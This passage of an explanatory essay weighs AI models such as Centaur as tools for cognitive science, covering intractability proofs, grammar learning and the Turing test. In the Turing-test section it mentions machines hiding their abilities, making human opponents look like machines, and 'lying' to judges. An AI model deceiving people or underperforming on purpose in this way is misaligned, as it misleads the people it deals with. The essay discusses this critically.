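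Binz and colleagues had reached a different conclusion about the same task. When they ran Centaur on its own, it earned an average of 54.12 points to people's 52.78, and they found that it explored about as much as people do. Two players can earn the same total through quite different choices, so the scores don't conflict with the later result. The findings about exploration are harder to reconcile. The two groups measured exploration differently, and Namazova and colleagues used the effect the task was designed to show.

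The third game, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, was not in Centaur's training data. The player has to work out an unstated rule, such as sorting cards by colour, from being told whether each choice is right, and then notice when the rule changes. Centaur made many more mistakes than people. It kept using old rules after a change, and it sometimes stopped following rules it had been using correctly. A specialised model was better both at predicting people's choices and at playing the game.

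A model can fail these tests for reasons that have little to do with psychology. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) observe that Centaur reads a description of each experiment, while people in the original often looked at pictures and had to respond in time. In a go/no-go task, for example, people press a key for one signal and hold back for another. Holding back is difficult because the hand is already moving, and text has no equivalent. The Centaur team did not test whether people given the text version would behave as they did in the original.

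Namazova and colleagues assessed Centaur as a simulator, without requiring it to explain anything. A simulator can be useful even if nobody understands it. AlphaFold, their example, makes its predictions without modelling how proteins fold. They call Centaur a significant step by this lower standard, but not yet a reliable substitute for participants.

### Tide tables

Olivia Guest, a computational cognitive scientist, argues in Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* that a system can predict what people will do without explaining it. She compares this to tide tables, which people used to predict high and low water long before anyone knew what caused the tides. A year earlier, she told The New York Times that prediction was "a red herring" in Centaur's case, because its makers had not used a theory of cognition to build it.

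An explanation of why people forget should let us predict what would make them forget less. The theory of gravity explains tides in this way, while a tide table only lists them for one harbour. With the theory, we can work out why most places have two high tides a day rather than one and what would happen if the moon were closer. It also applies to harbours that have no tide table.

Newell wanted a single system for many tasks, built from a small set of mechanisms that would soon fail if they were wrong. Centaur resembles that system in handling many tasks, but Binz and colleagues added about 100 million parameters to Llama to build it, or about ten for every choice in Psych-101. Testing on new participants shows that Centaur learned more than the individual records, but not that it would have failed to fit people's choices if they had behaved differently.

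Orr and colleagues argue that no serious theory of memory allows memories to become more available as time passes, or long lists to be easier to remember than short ones. Soar and ACT-R rule out such patterns. They think Centaur could have learned to reproduce these false patterns as easily as it learned the real ones, and conclude that it is on the way to a unified model of behaviour without cognition. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur does share one human weakness. In a study based on economic games, it predicted the moves of other people with 64% accuracy but those of an artificial agent with only 35%, and people had shown the same pattern. This finding describes Centaur after training on human data, so it does not address Orr and colleagues' objection, which concerns what the same training would have produced from other data.

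Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, say that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human cognition, so it behaves in wildly implausible ways when someone changes an experiment slightly or gives it absurd instructions. In their tests, its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. They also say that even if Centaur had behaved like a person throughout, it would be unclear what anyone had learned about the mind.

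Reaction times matter here because Newell used them to distinguish between methods that give the same answers. People take longer to choose when they are less certain, so Binz and colleagues tried to predict reaction times from the spread of Centaur's probabilities, which they used as a measure of uncertainty. It accounted for more of the variation in people's reaction times than the same measure from Llama or the specialised models. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues reply in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) that this measure comes entirely from the predicted choices. A model that predicts an even split between two options will also predict that people hesitate, whatever mental process they use to choose. The time Centaur takes to produce an answer depends on the computer running it.

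The evidence from brain scans has a similar weakness. In scans of 94 people doing the two-step task, Binz and colleagues could predict brain activity better from Centaur's internal activity than from Llama's. When they repeated the analysis on people reading sentences, Centaur's extra training improved the correlation by only about 0.007. Da Pelo and colleagues point out that a model and a person doing the same task must both keep track of its rewards and stages. Their activity can therefore be correlated even if they use that information quite differently.

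Da Pelo and colleagues also question whether the psychological training was necessary for good predictions. They gave five general language models a description of how rewards work in the two-step task and report a fit close to Centaur's. This is weak evidence, as they partly acknowledge. They could not get the models' probabilities directly, so they asked for each choice 150 times and counted the answers. But they used a setting meant to make a model always give its most likely answer, so the counts may reflect leftover randomness in the service more than the model's uncertainty.

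They also give Centaur 0.42 out of 1 for cognitive plausibility. Half of the score depends on whether a model contains the mechanisms that existing theories attribute to people, such as learning a little from each reward during the task. Centaur loses marks here because its parameters don't change during the task. The score is a fair check on claims that Centaur works the way people do according to current theories, but it wouldn't help anyone recognise a model that used a mechanism nobody had thought of.

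Some of this criticism targets claims that Binz and colleagues have since softened. Orr and colleagues note that an early version of the paper called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition, and that the published version makes a weaker claim. In their conclusion, Binz and colleagues leave turning the model into a unified theory to future research. The main disagreement is about whether a model that predicts well is a step towards such a theory.

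### From a prediction to an explanation

Tide tables were useful to science because they set out a regularity that any theory of the tides would have to match. Binz and colleagues include a small study in which they used Centaur in a similar way.

In the original experiment, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts had rated them well. The experts were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. The team asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to read the records and suggest how people were deciding. One suggestion was that people pick the product with more good ratings, using the best expert's rating only to break ties. The team wrote this as a formula, and it fitted people's choices better than the three strategies in the original study. On a measure of fit with a penalty for extra parameters, where lower is better, the formula scored 181.7 and Centaur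 scored 72.5.

The gap showed that people's choices had some pattern which the formula missed. The team looked at the ten choices where Centaur did well and the formula did worst. In all of them, the person had picked the product with fewer good ratings but the approval of a better expert. They therefore replaced the strict rule with a mixture of the two methods:

score = σ × (best-expert score) + (1 − σ) × (number of good ratings)

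The best-expert score gives the four experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and σ is a number between 0 and 1 that can differ from person to person. In one of the ten cases, the first and last experts liked product A, and everyone except the first liked product B. B has more good ratings, 3 to 2, so B wins under the strict rule. But A has the higher best-expert score, 1.125 to 0.875. In the mixture, A wins for anyone whose σ is above 0.8, and the participant chose A. The new formula scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur.

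This is the best evidence so far that Centaur can help researchers find an explanation, in this case a formula that anyone can read. They used Centaur to identify which of an earlier formula's mistakes were worth investigating. People's choices are partly random, so a researcher cannot otherwise tell whether a bad prediction means that the theory is wrong or that the person pressed the wrong key. Earlier predictive models used in this way needed a large dataset for each experiment, but this experiment had fewer than 100 participants. The new formula still needs to be tested on new people, because the team tested it on the same participants whose choices had suggested it.

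The study also bears on a warning in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (Van Rooij and Guest, 2026). Van Rooij and Guest think psychology has weak theoretical foundations and relies too much on experiments that test for effects, while AI has a history of mistaking its products for theories of the mind, or for minds. Combining the two fields could make both problems worse. According to Radboud University, they warn psychologists against treating predictions as theories, trying to automate science, and treating AI systems as minds, which they reject partly on mathematical grounds. Guest says researchers who let AI do the theorising may get stuck in existing theories and lose the skill themselves.

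DeepSeek-R1's suggestion looks like an example of getting stuck. It combined two decision rules that psychologists already knew, although Binz and colleagues had not seen them combined in this way. But people did much of the work by picking the suggestion out of several, turning it into a formula, studying its failures and finding the correction. Van Rooij and Guest don't want the two fields to separate, and suggest that the fields can help each other by studying the scope and limits of computational models of cognition. Centaur was most useful in this study for exposing the limits of a simpler model.

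### Learning grammar from what a child hears

Centaur cannot show how people acquire their abilities, because it was built from a model already trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. To find out what a child could learn from experience, a researcher has to train a model on about as much experience as a child has.

Grammar is a good subject for studying human minds with AI models. English speakers turn "The boy can swim" into a question by moving "can" to the front. From this, a child could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb. The first rule turns "The boy who is sleeping can swim" into "Is the boy who sleeping can swim?", while the second turns it into "Can the boy who is sleeping swim?" Children consistently prefer rules of the second kind, which depend on a sentence's structure rather than its word order. Some linguists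 think children must be born with this preference, since most of the sentences they hear fit both rules.

In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) trained two types of neural network on transcripts of speech to children, using about as much as a child hears. Neither type had a built-in preference for rules based on sentence structure. Both became good at predicting the next word, but their handling of questions was closer to an incorrect rule for forming them than to the correct one. Yedetore and colleagues conclude that, to generalise as people do, a network trained only on text needs stronger built-in preferences than these networks have.

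This does not prove that children are born with a rule of grammar. Children also see what people are talking about and hear how they say it, and some other general-purpose network might do better with the same transcripts. But we can learn more about children from this result than from the perfect grammar of a commercial language model, because the researchers knew what their networks had been trained on and what the networks had started with. If the networks had learned the right rule, that would have been strong evidence that a learner can pick it up from speech without a special preference for it. The experiment could have gone either way, and it needed only small networks that can do little except predict words.

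### A workspace inside a language model

A network that has learned only grammar can't help explain how a whole mind fits together. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed one explanation, global workspace theory, in the 1980s. According to this theory, the mind has many specialised processes that work side by side, and a shared workspace that can hold very little at a time. Whatever enters the workspace becomes available to all the processes. For example, a driver who notices a siren can pull over, mention it to her passenger and remember it later.

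In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported finding internal structure resembling a global workspace in a language model. If the resemblance is real, a workspace can develop in a system that has no brain, through training rather than design. This would make it more plausible that a workspace is a good solution to the problem, faced by any general system, of getting information from one specialised part to all the others that might need it. Biologists reason similarly about the eyes of octopuses and humans, which evolved separately and both have a lens that focuses light on a retina.

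The comparison with eyes is imperfect because a language model does not develop separately from people. It learns from what they have written, so its organisation may partly reflect that of their minds. A workspace in a model does not show that people have one, because brains and language models are made of such different parts that one could have a workspace and the other could work without one. Many supporters of the theory also believe that information becomes conscious by entering the workspace. Finding a workspace in a machine would be evidence of consciousness only if they are right, which is still disputed.

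As with Newell and Simon's programs, researchers can experiment on the model directly. They can change one item in the supposed workspace and see which later answers change. They can also make the workspace larger or smaller. If a smaller one led to a particular kind of mistake, psychologists could look for the same mistake in people who have too much to keep in mind. If people didn't make it, that would be some evidence against the theory, or at least against that version of it.

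### Which research needs a general system

Explaining a single ability usually takes only a small model, which is also easier to understand. For example, the final formula for predicting which of two products a person will choose has two adjustable numbers for each person, and it does about as well as a model with 70 billion parameters. A large general model is worse than a small one for studying what children can learn, because its makers have already trained it on the experience whose effects the researcher wants to measure.

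Breadth is more useful to someone designing a new experiment. Binz and colleagues suggest using Centaur to find out in advance which design would produce the largest effect, or how many participants a study needs. A new task may have no specialised model, so researchers need one that can attempt almost any task. The model must also play whole games as people do, and Centaur's results on card sorting suggest that it is least reliable on unfamiliar tasks, where researchers would need it most. In the product study, Binz and colleagues used Centaur for something less demanding, predicting only the next choice. Breadth spares researchers from collecting a large dataset for each experiment, but where one already exists, a narrow predictor might do just as well.

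Only one of these uses, studying how a wide range of abilities work together, requires studying a general system itself. A researcher who wants to know whether general ability tends to produce a workspace has to examine systems with a good deal of general ability. But she does not have to wait for AGI, since Gurnee and colleagues could look for a workspace in an existing language model. She would learn more from several systems with different designs and training material than from a single system that could do everything, because one example cannot show which of its features general ability requires.

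## Is it feasible to learn a human-like mind from data?

Centaur learned from records of people's choices in psychology experiments. Someone with far more data and computing power might hope to train a model that behaves like a person in every situation. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that no method can do this in a realistic amount of time. It concludes that existing AI systems give a false picture of the mind and that psychologists should use AI differently. The paper's advice to psychologists is mostly good, but little of it depends on the proof.

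### Problems that grow too fast

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³. Otherwise, the problem is intractable.

Suppose we describe a situation by n yes-or-no facts, such as whether a traffic light is red. There are 2ⁿ possible situations, so a method that has to consider each of them quickly becomes impractical as n grows.

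| Facts (n) | n³ steps | 2ⁿ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,024 | a millionth of a second |
| 30 | 27,000 | about 1 billion | 1 second |
| 60 | 216,000 | about 10¹⁸ | 37 years |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | about 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more facts in the same time.

A problem with a huge number of cases may still be easy. There are ten billion pairs of numbers below 100,000, but a child can learn to add any of them, because one method works for every pair. Showing that a problem is intractable requires ruling out every such shortcut.

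That is very hard to do directly, so computer scientists usually compare problems with each other. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* gives the example of a large jigsaw puzzle with a misleading pattern, which might take too long to solve, though anyone can see whether a finished one is right. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would give us a quick method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no quick method exists for NP-hard problems, but nobody has proved it. According to the encyclopedia, the logician Kurt Gödel speculated in 1956 that a manageable amount of computing might settle a broad range of mathematical conjectures.

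### Dr. Ingenia's task

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. She can draw samples from a distribution D of what people might do in different situations. Each sample is a pair (s, b), where s is a situation written as a string of n zeros and ones, and b is something a person did in it. She must use these samples to produce a program A, of length at most K, that chooses a behaviour for any situation.

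Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ the set of those that people might show in situation s. With probability at least δ(n), Dr. Ingenia must find a program for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random is a human one. Both δ(n) and ε(n) can be tiny, as long as they shrink no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed number d. If there are eight possible behaviours and people might show two of them, the chance is 25%. With n at 100 and d at 2, a program that picks a human behaviour 25.01% of the time is good enough, and Dr. Ingenia needs to find such a program in only one attempt out of 10,000.

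She has other advantages over real engineers. Her data contain no errors, and she can use any method, including those not yet invented. She also knows that a suitable program exists, because van Rooij and colleagues grant that human thought is a form of computation. They argue that if the task is intractable even for her, it must be at least as hard for everyone else.

### The proof

The proof relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. We can draw pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n zeros and ones and y is a single 0 or 1. Someone promises us that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of length at most k always predicts y correctly from x, or no program of that length is right with a probability above

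1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c))

where c is a constant between 0 and 1. The extra term soon becomes negligible. If c is 0.5 and n is 10,000, it is 1/2¹⁰⁰. We have to say whether the pairs are perfectly predictable or essentially unpredictable. This sounds easy, but Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the puzzle is NP-hard.

Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose some method M solves Dr. Ingenia's task in polynomial time.
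2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle and give its pairs to M, with x as the situation, y as the behaviour and k as the length limit K. There are two possible behaviours and one is right, so chance is 1/2.
3. Run M many times, test each program it produces on fresh pairs, and keep the best one.
4. If that program clearly beats 1/2, answer that the pairs are predictable. Otherwise, answer that they are not.

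If the pairs are predictable, at least one run of M will very probably find a program that beats chance. If they are not, no program that short can beat chance. Testing is also quick, because tens of thousands of pairs are enough to distinguish 51% accuracy from 50%. M would therefore let us quickly solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and so every problem in NP.

The method makes random choices and may occasionally be wrong. Computer scientists use the name BPP for the class of problems that such methods can solve in polynomial time, so in symbols the result is

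AI-by-Learning is tractable ⇒ NP ⊆ BPP

where AI-by-Learning is the name of Dr. Ingenia's task. If we assume that NP ⊄ BPP, which implies the better-known assumption P ≠ NP, then M cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia Theorem.

### From the theorem to decoys

Every existing AI system came from a procedure that finished in a realistic time. Van Rooij and colleagues infer that no such system can have solved Dr. Ingenia's task, and so each must differ from people in exponentially many situations, however human it seems. They call these systems "decoys" and say that psychologists who treat them as models of the mind will get a distorted view of it. They also apply the argument to single abilities such as language and reasoning, because each has to work in an unlimited range of situations.

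They also reject the claim that AGI is inevitable and will arrive soon. They write that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. Van Rooij went further in the Dutch-language trade magazine Computable, calling it impossible to create AGI with human-level cognition.

Even if the theorem applies to human behaviour, we can't use it to determine whether a particular system is a decoy. It describes how fast the difficulty of learning grows as situations become more complex, but doesn't identify a level of complexity at which learning becomes infeasible. Centaur, for example, predicted the choices of new participants well above chance. Van Rooij and colleagues can answer that its experiments were simple, since they allow that the task may be solvable for trivially simple situations. But then we have to test a system to find out where it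 stops resembling people. When Centaur played whole games, it didn't explore or switch rules as people do, and this is better evidence that it is a decoy than anything in the theorem.

*The New Associationism* (2026) is more hopeful about what AI can teach us about how people learn. It accepts that AI systems are trained and function very differently from human minds, and asks what we would learn if they still proved to be useful models of human learning. A model of learning can be useful without reproducing human behaviour in every situation, since even two people who learn by the same process can behave quite differently because they have had different experiences.

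### Human behaviour is not arbitrary

Guerzhoy (2024) raises the main objection to the theorem in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. Dr. Ingenia's samples are supposed to come from human behaviour, but in step 2 of the proof, M receives pairs from any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle. M might learn human behaviour very well and still fail on these puzzles, in which case there is no contradiction.

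The proof works if M has to succeed on every distribution that a computer can sample from quickly. But as Guerzhoy points out, the task is then no longer about people. The theorem shows that no quick method can learn everything that is quick to compute, which computer scientists already knew.

He shows what goes wrong by replacing human behaviour with other tasks. Neural networks have learned to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. But if we put "classifying ImageNet photographs" in place of "behaving like a person", the same mathematics would "prove" that this is intractable. It would also "prove" that it is intractable to sort pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is obviously easy.

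Even if large jigsaws are hard in general, one with a clear picture on it may be easy. Human behaviour similarly has a good deal of structure that can help a learner. People who play chess usually follow the rules, so a learner can ignore most of the moves that a random program might make. A proof that human behaviour is hard to learn would need a precise mathematical description of that behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues use the symbol Bₛ for the behaviours that count as human-like, but their proof doesn't depend on what those behaviours are.

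This also undermines their claim to have found a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. They made Dr. Ingenia's work easier by giving her perfect data, but they may have made it much harder by requiring a method that works on every distribution.

A defender could try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour includes almost anything a computer can do. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves say that people with pen and paper can in principle compute any computable function. If so, some human behaviour would be as hard to predict as the output of a good cipher. Guerzhoy replies that people can't hold much in their heads, so they write down intermediate steps, which might make the behaviour easier to learn. If someone uses a secret key and we leave it out of the data, nobody could learn to predict what she writes, but we would learn nothing interesting about minds from that failure.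 And if a person follows a procedure because she was given instructions, those instructions are part of the situation, so a program that behaves as she does needs to have learned to follow instructions, not every possible procedure.

None of this shows that human behaviour is easy to learn, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it is.

### What a learner starts with

Every learner has inductive biases, built-in tendencies to prefer some patterns over others. No learner is better than the rest on every possible problem, but the right biases can make a particular problem much easier. Guerzhoy gives the example of convolutional neural networks, whose design suits natural images and made the early success on ImageNet possible. He thinks proving that human behaviour is unlearnable will probably require showing that no learner could have biases that suit it.

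A Neerlandistiek (2024) report on one of van Rooij's talks described the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This is more careful than the claim that creating human-like systems is intractable. A strong bias can work like an additional assumption, because it leads the learner to ignore most of the available programs.

Children pose a problem for the stronger claim. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that human thought is computation, and Dr. Ingenia can use any method, so she could use whatever method a child's brain uses. Children learn to behave like the people around them from imperfect data in less than 20 years. If the theorem ruled out learning human behaviour at the scale of ordinary life, it would also rule out the learning that children do.

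One answer is that children are born with excellent biases, which evolution took a very long time to find. The neural networks that were trained on speech to children and failed to learn how English forms questions may have lacked such a bias. Engineers might find the right biases extremely hard to discover, and Guerzhoy accepts that we may never know good biases for training AGI. But this is a guess, and the theorem doesn't establish how hard the search will be.

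His reply came out in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original paper. Guerzhoy (2026) added an argument from human origins in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*. If a physical process on Earth produced creatures with human language, and producing such creatures is intractable assuming P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. Guerzhoy would rather doubt that P ≠ NP than accept that something so unlikely happened.

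This argument is weaker than his first one. Evolution produced one kind of creature, while intractability is about how the work grows with the size of the problem. Evolution also didn't learn by sampling human behaviour, which is what Dr. Ingenia does. The argument does count against van Rooij and colleagues' broader claim that creating systems with human cognition is intractable by any method.

### Using AI without building a replica

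Van Rooij and colleagues use "makeism" to mean the belief that building a mind would be enough, and in some versions also necessary, to explain it. They find traces of this belief in Wendy Lehnert's 1977 work on programs that answer questions. Lehnert argued that running such a program lets researchers see where their model of the process fails. Van Rooij and colleagues agree that these failures are informative, but think the early researchers were wrong to assume that they could reproduce the ability itself.

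An alternative is to use concepts, formal models and proofs from AI to improve psychological theories. A psychologist starts by describing an ability as a problem, stating what information a person has and what the person must produce from it. The psychologist can then ask whether anything with limited time could solve that problem.

Suppose a researcher thinks that people pack for a trip by choosing the best possible set of items, where the value of each item depends on what else is in the bag. With 40 items to choose from, there are about a trillion possible sets, and no one knows a quick method that always finds the best one, so the theory can't be right as it stands. She might revise it to say that people treat the value of each item as depending on at most two others, which makes the problem tractable. The new theory predicts that people will pack badly when the values of many items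 depend on each other, which she can test. She can learn about how people pack in this way without building a machine to do it.

Guerzhoy's objection applies here too, since the bags people actually pack may all be easy cases. But if they are, the psychologist's next job is to say what makes them easy, which would improve her theory.

The proposal also allows computer simulations. Researchers can use them as thought experiments, for instance to find out whether a proposed mechanism could produce a certain effect or how a network would behave after damage. Newell and Simon did something similar when they tested a program against a person's protocol, although van Rooij and colleagues criticise Simon for claiming in 1957 that thinking machines already existed.

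Most of this advice would hold without the theorem, because it depends on Simon and Newell's point that different processes can produce the same behaviour. That point would apply even to a perfect replica. The year before the theorem appeared, Guest and Andrea Martin published a paper on how researchers draw conclusions about the brain from the behaviour of neural networks.

Without the theorem, though, there is no proof that the attempt to build a replica must fail, and a researcher could accept all the advice about theories and go on building. If the theorem did apply to human behaviour, it would also cause trouble for the proposal. Dr. Ingenia's methods include thinking carefully about the data, so scientists couldn't work out a complete model of human behaviour from observations either. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that cognitive science will be slow and its theories always conjectural,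 but working slowly doesn't make an intractable problem tractable. A better defence would be that a scientist wants an account of an ability that people can understand, and doesn't need a program that matches people in every situation.

### Capable systems that are not human-like

Van Rooij and colleagues treat their proof as covering "human-like or human-level" systems, but their formal task only concerns being human-like. For example, no person could multiply two 20-digit numbers within a second, so the right answer isn't in Bₛ, the set of human-like behaviours for that situation, and a program that gave it would fail.

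Someone who wants a machine to find new medicines or write mathematical proofs doesn't have to solve Dr. Ingenia's task, and can train the machine on something other than human behaviour. A chess program can learn from which moves led to wins, and a program that writes proofs can learn from whether each proof is valid. The theorem doesn't show that such systems are hard to build.

Learning from data has a mathematical limit, since no quick method can learn every function that is quick to compute. For example, an AGI probably couldn't learn to predict the output of a well-designed cipher without its key. But people can't do this either, so the limit is no reason to think a machine can't match or exceed them.

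The forum post *Computation complexity of AGI design* conjectures that, given a numerical measure of how intelligent a program is, the time needed to find the best program grows exponentially with the program's length. This is more relevant to capable systems because it would apply to AGI whether or not it resembled a person. However, the post offers no proof and acknowledges that we don't necessarily need the best program of a given length, since an engineer can stop at one that is good enough.

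## What a copy of human intelligence would add

Even if someone could build a replica of human intelligence, it wouldn't be obvious what to do with it. In 1995 Hayes and Ford pointed out that there is no shortage of humans, and that "we already have well-proven ways of making more of them". They thought that even high-quality human thinking was not in short supply. Almost thirty years later, Dietrich and colleagues made the same objection and compared building a replica to reinventing the wheel.

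Anyone who wants a replica therefore has to name something useful it would do that people can't. Turing's imitation game tests only how good a copy is, and Hayes and Ford thought it was a bad test even of that.

### Testing for no difference

Psychology students learn early not to design an experiment that succeeds by finding nothing. Hayes and Ford complain that Turing's game is an experiment of this kind. If the judge can't tell the machine from the person, there may be no difference to find, or the judge may have asked the wrong questions.

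One example comes from the original version of the imitation game, in which a man pretends to be a woman. The linguist Robin Lakoff had found that American women tend to use more colour words than men, and may distinguish crimson from scarlet where a man would say red. A judge who knew this would catch men whom other judges missed, until the men learned it too. Nobody knows how many more such differences there are, so a machine that passes today might fail against a better-informed judge.

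Judges' expectations also change over time. Eliza, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, struck some of its first users as quite human. By the time of the Loebner competition, judges recognised many programs as machines as soon as they saw a resemblance to Eliza. Some judges also mistook a woman for a machine because she wrote long, informative paragraphs.

The game also rewards a machine for hiding what it does better than people. Turing suggested that a machine could pretend to be worse at arithmetic than it was. Since the judge has to decide which player is the machine, a good player also tries to make its human opponent seem like the machine. Hayes and Ford concluded that winning would take "an artificial con artist" rather than an artificial intelligence.

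### What happened when machines passed

Hayes and Ford thought the test was so hard that nobody would take seriously a researcher who made passing it an immediate goal. Language models can now pass short versions of it. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes an experiment in which judges chatted with a person and a model and then decided which was the person. The paper on the experiment came out in May 2026 and covered 1,023 five-minute games, according to Particle News' *Study finds GPT-4.5 can be mistaken for a human*. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) also gives results from an earlier experiment, in which each judge talked to only one player.

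| Experiment | Player | Judged human |
|---|---|---|
| One player at a time | Eliza | 22% |
| One player at a time | GPT-4 with a persona | 54% |
| One player at a time | People | 67% |
| Person against model | GPT-4.5 without a persona | about 36% |
| Person against model | Llama 3.1 405B with a persona | 56% |
| Person against model | GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| Person against model, 15 minutes | GPT-5 | 59.3% |

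A persona is an instruction to play a certain kind of person. In the games against a person, anyone who voted that the model was human was also voting that the person was a machine. People therefore lost 73% of their games against GPT-4.5 with its persona.

These figures are a partial answer to Hayes and Ford's complaint that the game can't measure partial progress. A single game can only be won or lost, but an average over hundreds of games gives a scale, on which Eliza scores well below GPT-4.

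But it measures how human a player seems, not its ability. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without adding to its knowledge or improving its reasoning. In an earlier public test, judges most often said they had relied on a player's writing style (35%) or social and emotional traits (27%). *Identity from the Outside* warns that judges may be wrong about what swayed them, but the effect of the persona doesn't depend on their reports. Jones, one of the UC San Diego researchers, described the test as "a game about lying for the models" in Neuroscience News' *Advanced AI Passes the Turing Test for the First Time*. Hayes and Ford correctly predicted what the test would reward, although they were wrong about how hard it would be to pass.

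The winning models also didn't copy anyone in particular. *Identity from the Outside* distinguishes passing as a human from reproducing a specific person, and points out that a fictional persona has no original to compare it with. A company that wanted a copy of its best engineer would learn very little from a five-minute chat with a stranger. The paper also notes that judges who are experienced or familiar with language models are better at spotting them, as Hayes and Ford would have expected.

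### Birds and aeroplanes

Hayes and Ford compare attempts to copy human intelligence with early attempts to fly. They say that for centuries, artificial flight meant building a machine that flew like a bird. Inventors attached beaks to their machines or tried to make the wings flap, an idea that appears in Leonardo's notebooks and was still in a 1911 textbook on aeroplane design. Otto Lilienthal based the wings and tails of his gliders on bird anatomy.

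Hayes and Ford think it was reasonable for these inventors to copy as much of a bird as possible. Birds were the only working example, nobody knew how they stayed up, and copying them was a way to find out which parts mattered.

They say that progress came when engineers gave up imitation and set themselves functional goals. The Wright brothers divided flight into separate problems and solved them one at a time:

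- getting enough power from an engine for its weight
- producing lift
- keeping the aircraft from rolling to one side
- controlling pitch, which points the nose up or down, and yaw, which turns it left or right.

They used whatever worked, including box kites, launch catapults and vertical fins, none of which came from birds.

Hayes and Ford's best example is the airfoil, the wing shape that produces lift as air flows past it. Almost every bird depends on it, but they say nobody discovered it by looking at birds, because a real wing is too complex and flexible for the basic shape to stand out. Engineers found it through controlled experiments with artificial wings. Once they had a theory of how it worked, they could easily see it in a gull's wing. If this history is right, people came to understand birds better by building artificial wings.

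Hayes and Ford say that AI programs haven't failed just because they aren't like people, and that this difference is often precisely what makes them useful. They compare the programs to aeroplanes, which can fly at three times the speed of sound but can't land on a branch, and which nobody considers failures. Disguising a program's inhuman talents would be as pointless as adding a beak and feathers to an aeroplane.

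Banerjee (2025), in *When Planes Fly Better than Birds*, says that aviation borrowed ideas from birds before going in new directions, and Hayes and Ford agree that engineers still study them. The analogy is an argument against making resemblance to people the goal, but researchers can still study people for ideas.

### Whether intelligence has a measure of success

The analogy may fail because flight is much easier to recognise than intelligence. Anyone could see whether the Wrights' machine had left the ground and measure how far it went. Dietrich and colleagues say that we can recognise failed attempts at general intelligence, but that the criteria for success are ill-defined and philosophically controversial. If people couldn't have agreed on whether a machine was flying, inventors might have had good reason to ask how much it looked like a bird.

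Hayes and Ford could reply that the Wrights didn't need a definition of flight to measure lift. AI researchers can likewise check whether a proof is valid or a diagnosis is correct without agreeing on what intelligence is. This is a good reply for narrow programs, but AGI is supposed to handle a wide range of problems, and someone has to decide which problems that range should include.

One way to decide is to use the range of problems that humans handle, as the usual definition of AGI does. The lack of an agreed definition is therefore a reason to compare machines with people, but not to design them to work like people.

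Banerjee doubts the analogy for a different reason. He thinks intelligence is more closely tied to goals and values than flight is, and that we want AI systems to be safe, comprehensible and fair as well as effective. Two engineers with different politics can agree on how much lift a wing produces, but may disagree about whether a machine has made a fair decision. People's judgments may be the only available standard for such questions. But a machine could learn what people consider fair without having a mind like theirs.

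Someone who wants a replica can make the best use of the analogy by citing Hayes and Ford's own concession that copying birds once made sense. Nobody knows how human-like a system has to be to have general intelligence, so we may be in the same position as the inventors who put beaks on their flying machines in case beaks were needed. This would justify copying people as an experiment until researchers found out which parts they could leave out.

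### Duplicating the copy

A replica of human intelligence would be useful even though humans are not in short supply, because it would be a program, and programs are easy to copy. It takes decades to raise and educate a surgeon, and she can only advise one hospital at a time. If a program had her knowledge and judgment, a thousand hospitals could each run a copy.

The builders would first have to choose whom to copy. Dietrich and colleagues assume that people who want to replicate human intelligence want the best examples of it, but they think it implausible that any one person is the best at everything. A very good scientist may be very bad at dealing with people. A composite of the best scientist, the best negotiator and the best moral thinker would not be a copy of anyone, and Dietrich and colleagues doubt that it is even a coherent ideal.

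Copies also share their original's mistakes. Suppose three doctors each diagnose a condition correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority will be right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If three doctors are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority answer is right almost 90% of the time. Three identical copies of one doctor, given the same information, would all give the same answer, so consulting all three would leave accuracy at 80%. Dietrich and colleagues argue that groups usually solve problems best because their members have different abilities and points of view. The builders could give each copy different experiences, but the more this helped, the less the copies would resemble the original.

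A replica could also run faster than a person. At a hundred times human speed, it would do a year's thinking in less than four days. This would help a mathematician more than a botanist, who would still have to wait for plants to grow. Some AI pioneers hoped that a faster processor and more memory would turn a human-level machine into a superhuman one.

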